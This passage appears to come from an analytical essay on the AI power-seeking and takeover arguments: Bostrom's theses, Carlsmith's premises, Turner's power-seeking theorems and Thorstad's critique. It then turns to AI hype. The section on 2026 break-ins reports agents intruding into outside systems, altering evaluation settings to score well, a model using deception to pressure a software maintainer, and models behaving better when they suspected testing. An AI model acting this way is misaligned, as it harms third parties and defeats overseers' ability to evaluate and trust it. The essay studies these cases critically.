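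He draws support from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. On Hume's view, a machine could know everything about right and wrong and still not care. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because even if moral beliefs do motivate, a machine might have some other desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs.

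Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean that kind of skill, and leaves open whether a fully rational being would have to be good.

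The thesis is convincing, but the way engineers build a machine may make some goals more likely than others. Bostrom himself points out that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Language models are not copies of brains, but they learn from human writing, including a great deal about morality, so their intelligence and values don't come from independent sources.

### The same means to different ends

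Bostrom's other thesis, "instrumental convergence", is that some means help with nearly any goal. Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring someone coffee. It doesn't value its own survival, but it can't deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. Money, computers and information would also help it, as they would help a robot whose goal was to count grains of sand.

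These tendencies have exceptions. An agent usually has reason to keep its final goals, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. But Bostrom notes that if nobody would otherwise make a deal with it, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others check that it had done so.

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built this idea into an argument with six premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates them as claims about what will happen by 2070:

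- People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
- They will have strong incentives to do so.
- Agents with the goals people want them to have will be much harder to build than misaligned agents that still look attractive to use.
- Some of these misaligned agents will seek power over people in ways that have a large impact.
- The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
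- This loss will be an existential catastrophe.

*Power-seeking AI and existential risk* summarizes Carlsmith's 2021 report, in which he gave each premise a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. An increase of that size takes only a small change in each probability, since six premises at 61% each give about 5% and six at 68% give about 10%. A reader of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that 5% was far too low, because it meant being 95% confident that no such disaster would happen.

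### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that powerful agents are coming and asks why they would seek power over people. He finds that defenders of the argument move between three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

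An agent may not seek power even if power would be useful to it, because seeking power may conflict with its other goals. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Predicting what he will do requires knowing what he would give up as well as what he would gain.

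Showing that agents pursue power doesn't show how much of it they will pursue. Nearly everyone wants to be paid, but few people rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Thorstad thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could have it. For the argument to work, a machine must either care far too little about people losing control or care so much about something else that it outweighs that loss. For example, an agent that values each patient it cures at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at −1,000,000 would leave people in charge if taking over let it cure an extra thousand patients, but would take over if it could cure an extra two million.

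Many researchers expect training to produce badly misaligned goals, and they have examples of smaller failures. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can test more drugs.

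Thorstad replies that the agents in these examples were simple, and that language models understand instructions much better. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, asking whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research. The model refused and explained that this would cause unnecessary harm. This is a fair reply to the worry that a superintelligence would be too literal-minded to understand what people meant. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do, because acting on the right answer to an ethical question, unlike knowing it, may mean failing at a task.

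### Two rooms and a switch

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. The best-known theorem is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The theorem concerns an agent that moves through a small world of separate states and gets a reward in each one. The list of rewards represents the agent's goal.

In the main example, the agent can shut itself down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can never go back. Each room has a doorway and two spots beyond it. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay on either spot indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay on only one and must leave the other immediately after reaching it.

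Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s*, the formula is

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × the average, over many goals, of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from there if it always acts as well as possible. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front converts the total into an amount per step.

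Suppose that every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets only one random number, so its power is 1/2. In the right-hand room it can choose the better of two, which averages 2/3. In the left-hand room, an agent that cares almost equally about all future steps has a power of about 7/12. Half the time, the better state is the one where it can stay. Otherwise, its best option is to go back and forth, which earns the average of the two.

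Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking any goal, shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting the versions that favour each option. For example, a goal might give a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. This world has eight states, so that goal has eight versions. If the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, shutting down is best under one version and entering a room is best under four. Under the other three, the choice makes no difference because the reward is at the starting point or in a doorway, where the agent can't stay.

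At least as many goals favour going to the right-hand room as to the left-hand one. For any goal that favours going left, swapping the rewards of the two rooms produces a goal that favours going right, because the agent can do on the right everything it could do on the left. Some goals favour going right both before and after the swap. For example, if the reward is 3 on the left-hand spot where the agent can't stay, 2 on the matching spot on the right, and 0 elsewhere, going left earns an average of 1.5 a step and going right earns 2. After the swap, going left earns 1 and going right earns 3.

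The same reasoning applies wherever one choice leads to more lasting possibilities than another. Shutdown leads to only one such possibility, so avoiding it is better for most goals. In the video game *Pac-Man*, most ways of assigning rewards make it better to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

The result isn't true by definition, because the route to more power isn't always the better one for most goals. In one example from Turner and colleagues, one route leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is better for two-thirds of the goals because gaining the extra power means a detour. They say their theorems do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. The theorems cover agents that act perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe, and trained systems rarely act perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the requirement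 of perfect action and considered many other ways of making decisions, including some based on learning.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad first objects that the theorem is about the wrong step. Avoiding shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop a machine that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that a machine would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents would gather resources at the expense of others. "Power" in their sense is also compatible with kindness, since an agent that wants to save whales has more power when it is in a better position to save them.

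His second objection changes the two-room example by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. The agent can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem now implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland.

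Defenders could accept this, but then engineers could apparently make dangerous agents safe by giving them somewhere harmless to go. Defenders could instead say that an intelligent agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and treat Dreamland as little better than being switched off. Thorstad sympathises with this answer, but anyone who gives it abandons the proof's method of counting states without asking what they are like.

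Dreamland seriously weakens the theorem as a guide to real machines, because the vote depends on how someone has divided the world into states, much as Legg and Hutter's scores depend on the choice of computer. It weakens the informal argument less. Money is useful because it buys things that differ in ways people and machines might care about, not because it gives access to many nearly identical states. For example, a machine trying to cure cancer would find a laboratory very useful and Dreamland useless.

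Finally, Thorstad argues that what an agent would do with shuffled goals is little evidence of what it will do with its actual goals. He considers an agent that gives shutdown a reward of 3, the two spots on the left 2 each, the two on the right 1 each, and everything else 0, so it will shut itself down. If we shuffle those rewards at random, shutdown remains the best choice in the long run only about 19% of the time, but the agent doesn't act on shuffled rewards. Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements of values on which he would harm her, but it doesn't make him any more likely to harm her.

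This objection is the most important because the theorem doesn't cover which goals training is likely to produce. Shuffled goals matter only if training could easily have produced them. Developers don't choose goals at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, but they can't specify them exactly either. How far training tends to miss the intended goals is an engineering question that can't be settled by a theorem about all possible goals.

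### A narrower defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. He drops the rooms and rewards and considers any agent that faces a series of choices and chance events and tries to get the best outcome according to its own goals. To represent complete ignorance of those goals, he imagines drawing them at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth.

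But Tarsney also proves that this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do. Suppose one choice would give an agent a newspaper and another an oil well. Each makes some things possible that the other doesn't, and which is better depends on what the agent wants. He finds that no general notion of power can rank every pair of options like these.

The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Being able to bring about any outcome it liked would be at least as good for the agent as any other position, whatever its goal. So the argument is weakest for today's agents, which choose between small advantages of different kinds, and strongest for the superintelligence that Bostrom had in mind. Tarsney still doesn't endorse the whole argument for catastrophe, because he thinks it unclear whether removing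 unwanted tendencies through training will be hard.

Nathaniel Sharadin has argued that extreme power often does no more for a goal than moderate power, and that seeking it has downsides. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reply that some goals have no natural limit. An agent that aims to maximise pleasure, for example, could always use more power, unlike one that only aims to have fun tonight. They also argue that the downsides of taking over would be very small for a sufficiently superior machine.

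Whether a machine would try to take over depends partly on how easily it could. If a takeover would be difficult and risky, a machine with modest aims has a good reason not to attempt one, but that reason weakens as a takeover gets easier.

Another doubt is whether advanced machines will pursue goals consistently. They might act on habits from training, each taking over in certain situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a generally intelligent machine would have to be able to plan, and that by planning it would learn that power is useful. Even habits could be dangerous if training had selected them for getting results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also mention Carlsmith's view that many people would take control of humanity if they could do it safely. Thorstad believes the opposite. There is little evidence for either view, because hardly anyone has had the chance to take control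 safely.

A machine with no misaligned goals could also seek power because its owner told it to. Training machines to follow instructions makes this danger worse.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. These cases are better evidence of how agents behave than any argument about possible minds, but the developers had set the agents to attack computers, so it is not surprising that they tried to break into something.

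In July a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They were apparently not after the answers, and METR did not report that they wanted control for its own sake. According to an OpenAI account quoted in thezvi's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also got into the company's own research computers in July and changed the settings of an evaluation.

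This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents took access to other people's computers because it was useful for doing well on the test, though nobody had given them the goal of controlling those computers. This supports the claim that agents will sometimes pursue power because it is useful, but it doesn't show that they would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. About 500 of the agents that had been in contact did not join in.

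Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and continuing with the task. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it called the behaviour misaligned when it could have blamed the setup alone.

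Motives are hard to establish in all these cases. Investigators rely partly on the reasoning that models write down, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that this may not accurately reflect what happens inside the models. An agent seeking a high score and one seeking lasting control could also take the same first steps, since access would help both.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute is relevant to Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o. In July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.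 So a model can give the right moral answer and still act against it when it has a task to finish.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, possibly because training had improved them. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so some may have behaved better because they suspected they were being watched.

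## Whether talk of machine intelligence is commercial exaggeration

Nolan Higdon, a media scholar, argues in Random Lengths News that the agents behind the break-ins of 2026, which attacked outside companies during a test, were too stupid to follow basic instructions. He calls fear of superintelligent machines "far too friendly to AI" and thinks the real danger is that people are putting unintelligent systems in charge of important decisions. He also says the industry needs investors to keep believing in AGI, since OpenAI alone expects to run up $115 billion in debt by 2029.

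A full version of the hype objection explains how so many people could believe something false. Researchers gave their field a flattering name, and people who read fluent text imagine a mind behind it. Companies then raise money by promising what the machines will become, and change the definitions when it suits them. All of this has happened to some extent.

### The name

In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, and three others asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of research. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four thought ten scientists could make "a significant advance" in two months on at least one of several problems, including using language,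 forming concepts and getting machines to improve themselves.

McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for effect. He had been editing a collection of papers with Claude Shannon, who wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. They called it *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian. He recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that he therefore wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" when naming the summer project. He believed it had worked. When he and Marvin Minsky proposed an AI laboratory to Jerry Wiesner at MIT in 1958, they got an enthusiastic reception instead of a blank stare.

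Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the proposal was meant to secure funding and did not define intelligence. Without an agreed definition, researchers changed what they counted as intelligence as machines succeeded at more tasks. Often a task stopped counting once a machine could do it. Few people now think a computer needs intelligence to play chess, for example.

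The name raised only a modest sum. The proposers asked for $15,000 and got $7,500, and McCarthy doubted that they spent it all. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* concedes that companies use the term to sell ordinary software, but defends it as an accurate description of what the founders hoped to build. A Mars exploration society can likewise have an accurate name before it has been to Mars. Businesses also did not always welcome the idea. By McCarthy's account, IBM was "intolerant" of AI from 1959 until about 1983.

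### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for a keyword, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the result into a ready-made reply. When a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, it answered, "Your boyfriend made you come here." If it found no keyword, it used a stock remark such as "Please go on."

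Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. People now call this habit of reading a mind into a program's output the ELIZA effect. Today's chatbots encourage it much more strongly, because they write far better than ELIZA and their developers have them say "I".

The ELIZA effect is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression that a chatbot is clever or kind, including the impressions of interrogators in Turing's game. But it affects only people. Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of who or what wrote it, so the effect can't explain why Lean accepted Claude's proof.

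### Money raised and lost

Investors pay for what they expect a company to earn later, so a promise can raise its value today. Suppose they think AGI would make a company worth $10 trillion. Persuading them that its chance of achieving AGI is 10% instead of 5% adds $500 billion to what they should be willing to pay for the whole company. Pontus Wärnestål, a researcher at Halmstad University, makes this point in Realtid's *AI-forskaren*, though he thinks some of the people making the promises believe them.

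Earlier periods of optimism about AI ended in disappointment. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that no part of AI had had the impact its researchers had promised, and the council cut its support. In the 1980s companies bought "expert systems", programs built from rules that specialists supplied, along with special computers to run them. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987.

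This history should make anyone wary of predicted dates. It gives less support to the view that machines will never become more intelligent than people. Computers did eventually beat the world chess champion, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline, and they now translate well enough for millions of people to rely on them.

### AGI in a contract

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. A great deal of money therefore depended on what "AGI" meant. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's wording from then on.

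OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, a definition too vague to settle a dispute between two companies. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had used a different test. Under that test, OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared it had AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) said the payments would continue until 2030, up to a limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

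The episode shows that companies will define AGI by whatever they can write into a contract, but not that they made the definition easy to meet. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by disputing it, and the profit test and the panel made a premature declaration harder. By the time Greg Brockman announced the AGI era in September 2026, declaring AGI would no longer have freed OpenAI from those payments, though it could still impress customers and investors.

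### Con, snake oil and ideology

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender, who devised the octopus thought experiment with Koller, and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term that lumps together unrelated kinds of automation, such as face recognition and chatbots, so that the success of one makes the others look good. They recommend asking what a system automates, what its inputs and outputs are, how it has been evaluated, and who benefits or is harmed.

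These are good questions to ask anyone selling AI, but the answers don't always support the sceptic. In October 2026, OpenAI's model was usually given a single prompt about an open problem, and in hundreds of cases it produced new mathematics.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue separately that people can keep power over capable machines, are more selective in their criticism. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024) they accept that chatbots and image generators are real advances, though oversold. Their main target is software sold to predict what will happen to individual people, such as whether they will commit a crime or do well in a job. One example is a program from the health-records company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers checked it against patient records at the University of Michigan and found that it had missed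 about two-thirds of the cases. Its failure is weak evidence about language models, which work differently and do a different job.

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres emphasize ideology more than money. They trace the wish to build AGI to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those movements back to eugenics. But an idea with disreputable origins can still be true. Their account also fits awkwardly with the charge of commercial exaggeration, since people driven by ideology believe what they say. Their practical point is stronger. Engineers can test a bridge against the loads it is meant to carry, but nobody can list all the tests needed for a machine that is meant to do anything.

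### Fear as advertising

A machine that could wipe out humanity would have to be extremely powerful, so people who warn about it also flatter the company that makes it. Bender and Hanna therefore see AI's boosters and its prophets of doom as promoting the same view of its power. The psychologist Gary Marcus agrees that the warnings help AI companies, but thinks most of the "doomers" had good intentions. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that they wanted to slow AI down but instead gave its makers "essentially free publicity" and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

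That is plausible, and it would be true even if the warnings were correct. The stronger claim, that companies spread fear in order to sell, is hard to reconcile with what their leaders did in 2026. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* describes how both men softened their forecasts while their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then. Amodei, who had said half of all white-collar jobs were at risk, now talked about workers becoming ten times as productive.

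If frightening people is good for business, it is hard to explain why the warnings stopped when they did. A critic might reply that alarm attracts attention and reassurance attracts shareholders, but if both count as advertising, nothing an executive says could be evidence against the theory. Fear of unemployment also differs from fear of extinction, so the episode doesn't settle why Amodei gives his gloomier warnings.

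### False claims before regulators

The best evidence of exaggeration comes from law enforcement. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, started more than a dozen cases over AI claims in 2025. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues companies that mislead investors.

Albert Saniger, the founder of the start-up Nate and the defendant in an SEC case, raised more than $40 million for a shopping app that supposedly completed purchases "without human intervention", with a success rate of 93 to 97%. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* reports the government's allegation that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that workers in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. The law firm expected his case to be the first of this kind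 to move towards trial, since earlier defendants had settled or pleaded guilty.

Other cases have ended. In January 2025, the FTC concluded its case against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" (FTC, 2025). The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) covers a more recent settlement.

| Company | Claim | Regulator's account | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
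| Delphia | AI that predicts which companies will "make it big" | It lacked the AI abilities it advertised | $225,000 penalty | Quinn Emanuel |
| Kubient | AI that catches advertising fraud | The company made up the results | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison | Quinn Emanuel |
| DoNotPay | A substitute for a human lawyer | The company never tested it against one | $193,000 | FTC |
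| Workado | Detects AI writing with 98% accuracy | 53% on general text | Must have evidence for future claims | FTC |
| Air AI | Buyers would make substantial earnings | False promises about earnings and refunds | $18 million judgment, of which $50,000 is payable; ban on selling business opportunities | FTC |
| Cox Media | AI that targets advertisements using overheard conversations | It used no voice data | $880,000 | The Desk |

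Workado's detector was barely more accurate than a coin toss would be if people had written half the texts. Regulators can also change their minds, as the FTC did in December 2025 when it cancelled its own order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order* explains that the commission no longer thought the facts it had alleged amounted to a violation of the law, and considered the order a burden on innovation.

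All these companies made claims about products they were already selling, which an investigator could check. Fleischaker advises companies that statements about plans may carry a different legal risk from statements about what a product does now. Someone who announces superintelligence by 2030 is therefore much safer from the FTC than someone who announces a robot lawyer, regardless of which claim is more exaggerated. The fraud cases also don't show how capable the best systems are. Nate allegedly passed off people's work as a machine's, but such cases don't affect whether the Riemann proof is valid.

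### The record of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that most groups had underestimated AI progress. If the industry had fooled everyone about its machines, people should have overestimated it instead. The general public and the superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the company leaders tended to expect too much, and only slightly.

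| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

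Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that optimists were right. But he was also scoring his own forecasts, and his worst ones were too cautious. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough in mathematics, and Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

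Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skills, forecasts were 20 points too low. Scores like these can also rise because developers tune their models to the tests, though that is a weak explanation when models solve problems nobody had solved before.

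Todd advises assuming that whatever company leaders promise in six months will take between six and 18. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in six months. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) calls this an utter failure and describes such executives as "desperate PR men". According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), Anthropic has since told regulators that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026. That was 18 months after the forecast, and at a single company that has strong reasons to use Claude.

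Critics have a better case against forecasts of AI's effects on the world. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast, which came true, from the prediction that it would transform the world. He asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output so far, which is what he and most other forecasters expected.

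### Revenue and share prices

Companies can exaggerate revenue, though less easily than intelligence. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in combined revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. In September the press widely put OpenAI's revenue at $70 billion a year. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), that this figure counted the full value of sales made through partners.

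The correction matters, but the forecast was still too low. With OpenAI at about $50 billion and Anthropic at about $65 billion, Todd's figure for September, the total was already $25 billion above what the superforecasters had expected for December. Anthropic also counts its partners' sales in full, so a stricter total would be lower. High revenue also doesn't mean a company is profitable. In the third quarter OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

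Investors seem to have begun doubting the commercial promise of AI. The Nasdaq, an American share index full of technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

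Those worries are about money, and investors can pay too much for a technology that works, because competition may give most of the benefit to customers. British railway shares lost more than half their value in the late 1840s, but the trains kept running. Share prices can also swing without a matching change in what a company's technology can do. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of going on sale in November, but by 4 December they stood about 45% above it, according to Fortune.

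### How much a motive should count

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has made a breakthrough. If it has, there is a 95% chance that it will say so. If it hasn't, it needs money badly enough that there is a 90% chance it will say so anyway. For someone who knows about this motive, the company's announcement should raise the probability of a breakthrough only from 20% to 21%.

A company's motive to exaggerate doesn't refute its claim, so an announcement shouldn't make readers believe the claim less than before. They should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. If an outside tester confirms 95% of real breakthroughs and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, a confirmation would raise the probability that a breakthrough is real from 20% to 83%. A proof check by Lean is this kind of evidence. A company's own score on a benchmark it chose is much more like the announcement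 itself.

Critics of AI also sell books and newsletters. That doesn't show that they are wrong, but Marcus's confident dismissal of Schmidt's forecast needed checking as much as the forecast did.

### People with nothing to sell

Samuel Butler was not selling machines when he wrote in 1863 that they might overtake people. Higdon himself mentions Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who worked for Anthropic and OpenAI and recently left the industry because of his fears. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have called for an international effort to find ways to manage the speed of AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Many presumably own shares in their employers and could lose money if development slowed.

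Salesmanship doesn't explain these warnings well, but they could still be wrong for other reasons. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it, so a survey of AI companies will find many believers whether or not they are right. Working among believers may strengthen the belief, and it is flattering to think one's work will decide humanity's fate. These possible biases are reasons not to count the 1,350 signatures as independent pieces of evidence.

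Geoffrey Hinton has already made one sincere mistake of this sort. In 2016 he predicted that computers would replace radiologists in reading scans within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation of why that didn't happen. AI made reading scans cheaper, so hospitals did more of them and still needed radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and spent all his time interpreting images.

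Townhall concludes that politicians shouldn't regulate AI based on such forecasts. But Hinton was wrong about hospitals and the demand for scans, and he says AI is now taking over the part of the work he had in mind. Asking what he had to gain could not have revealed his mistake, because finding it required knowing what radiologists do all day.
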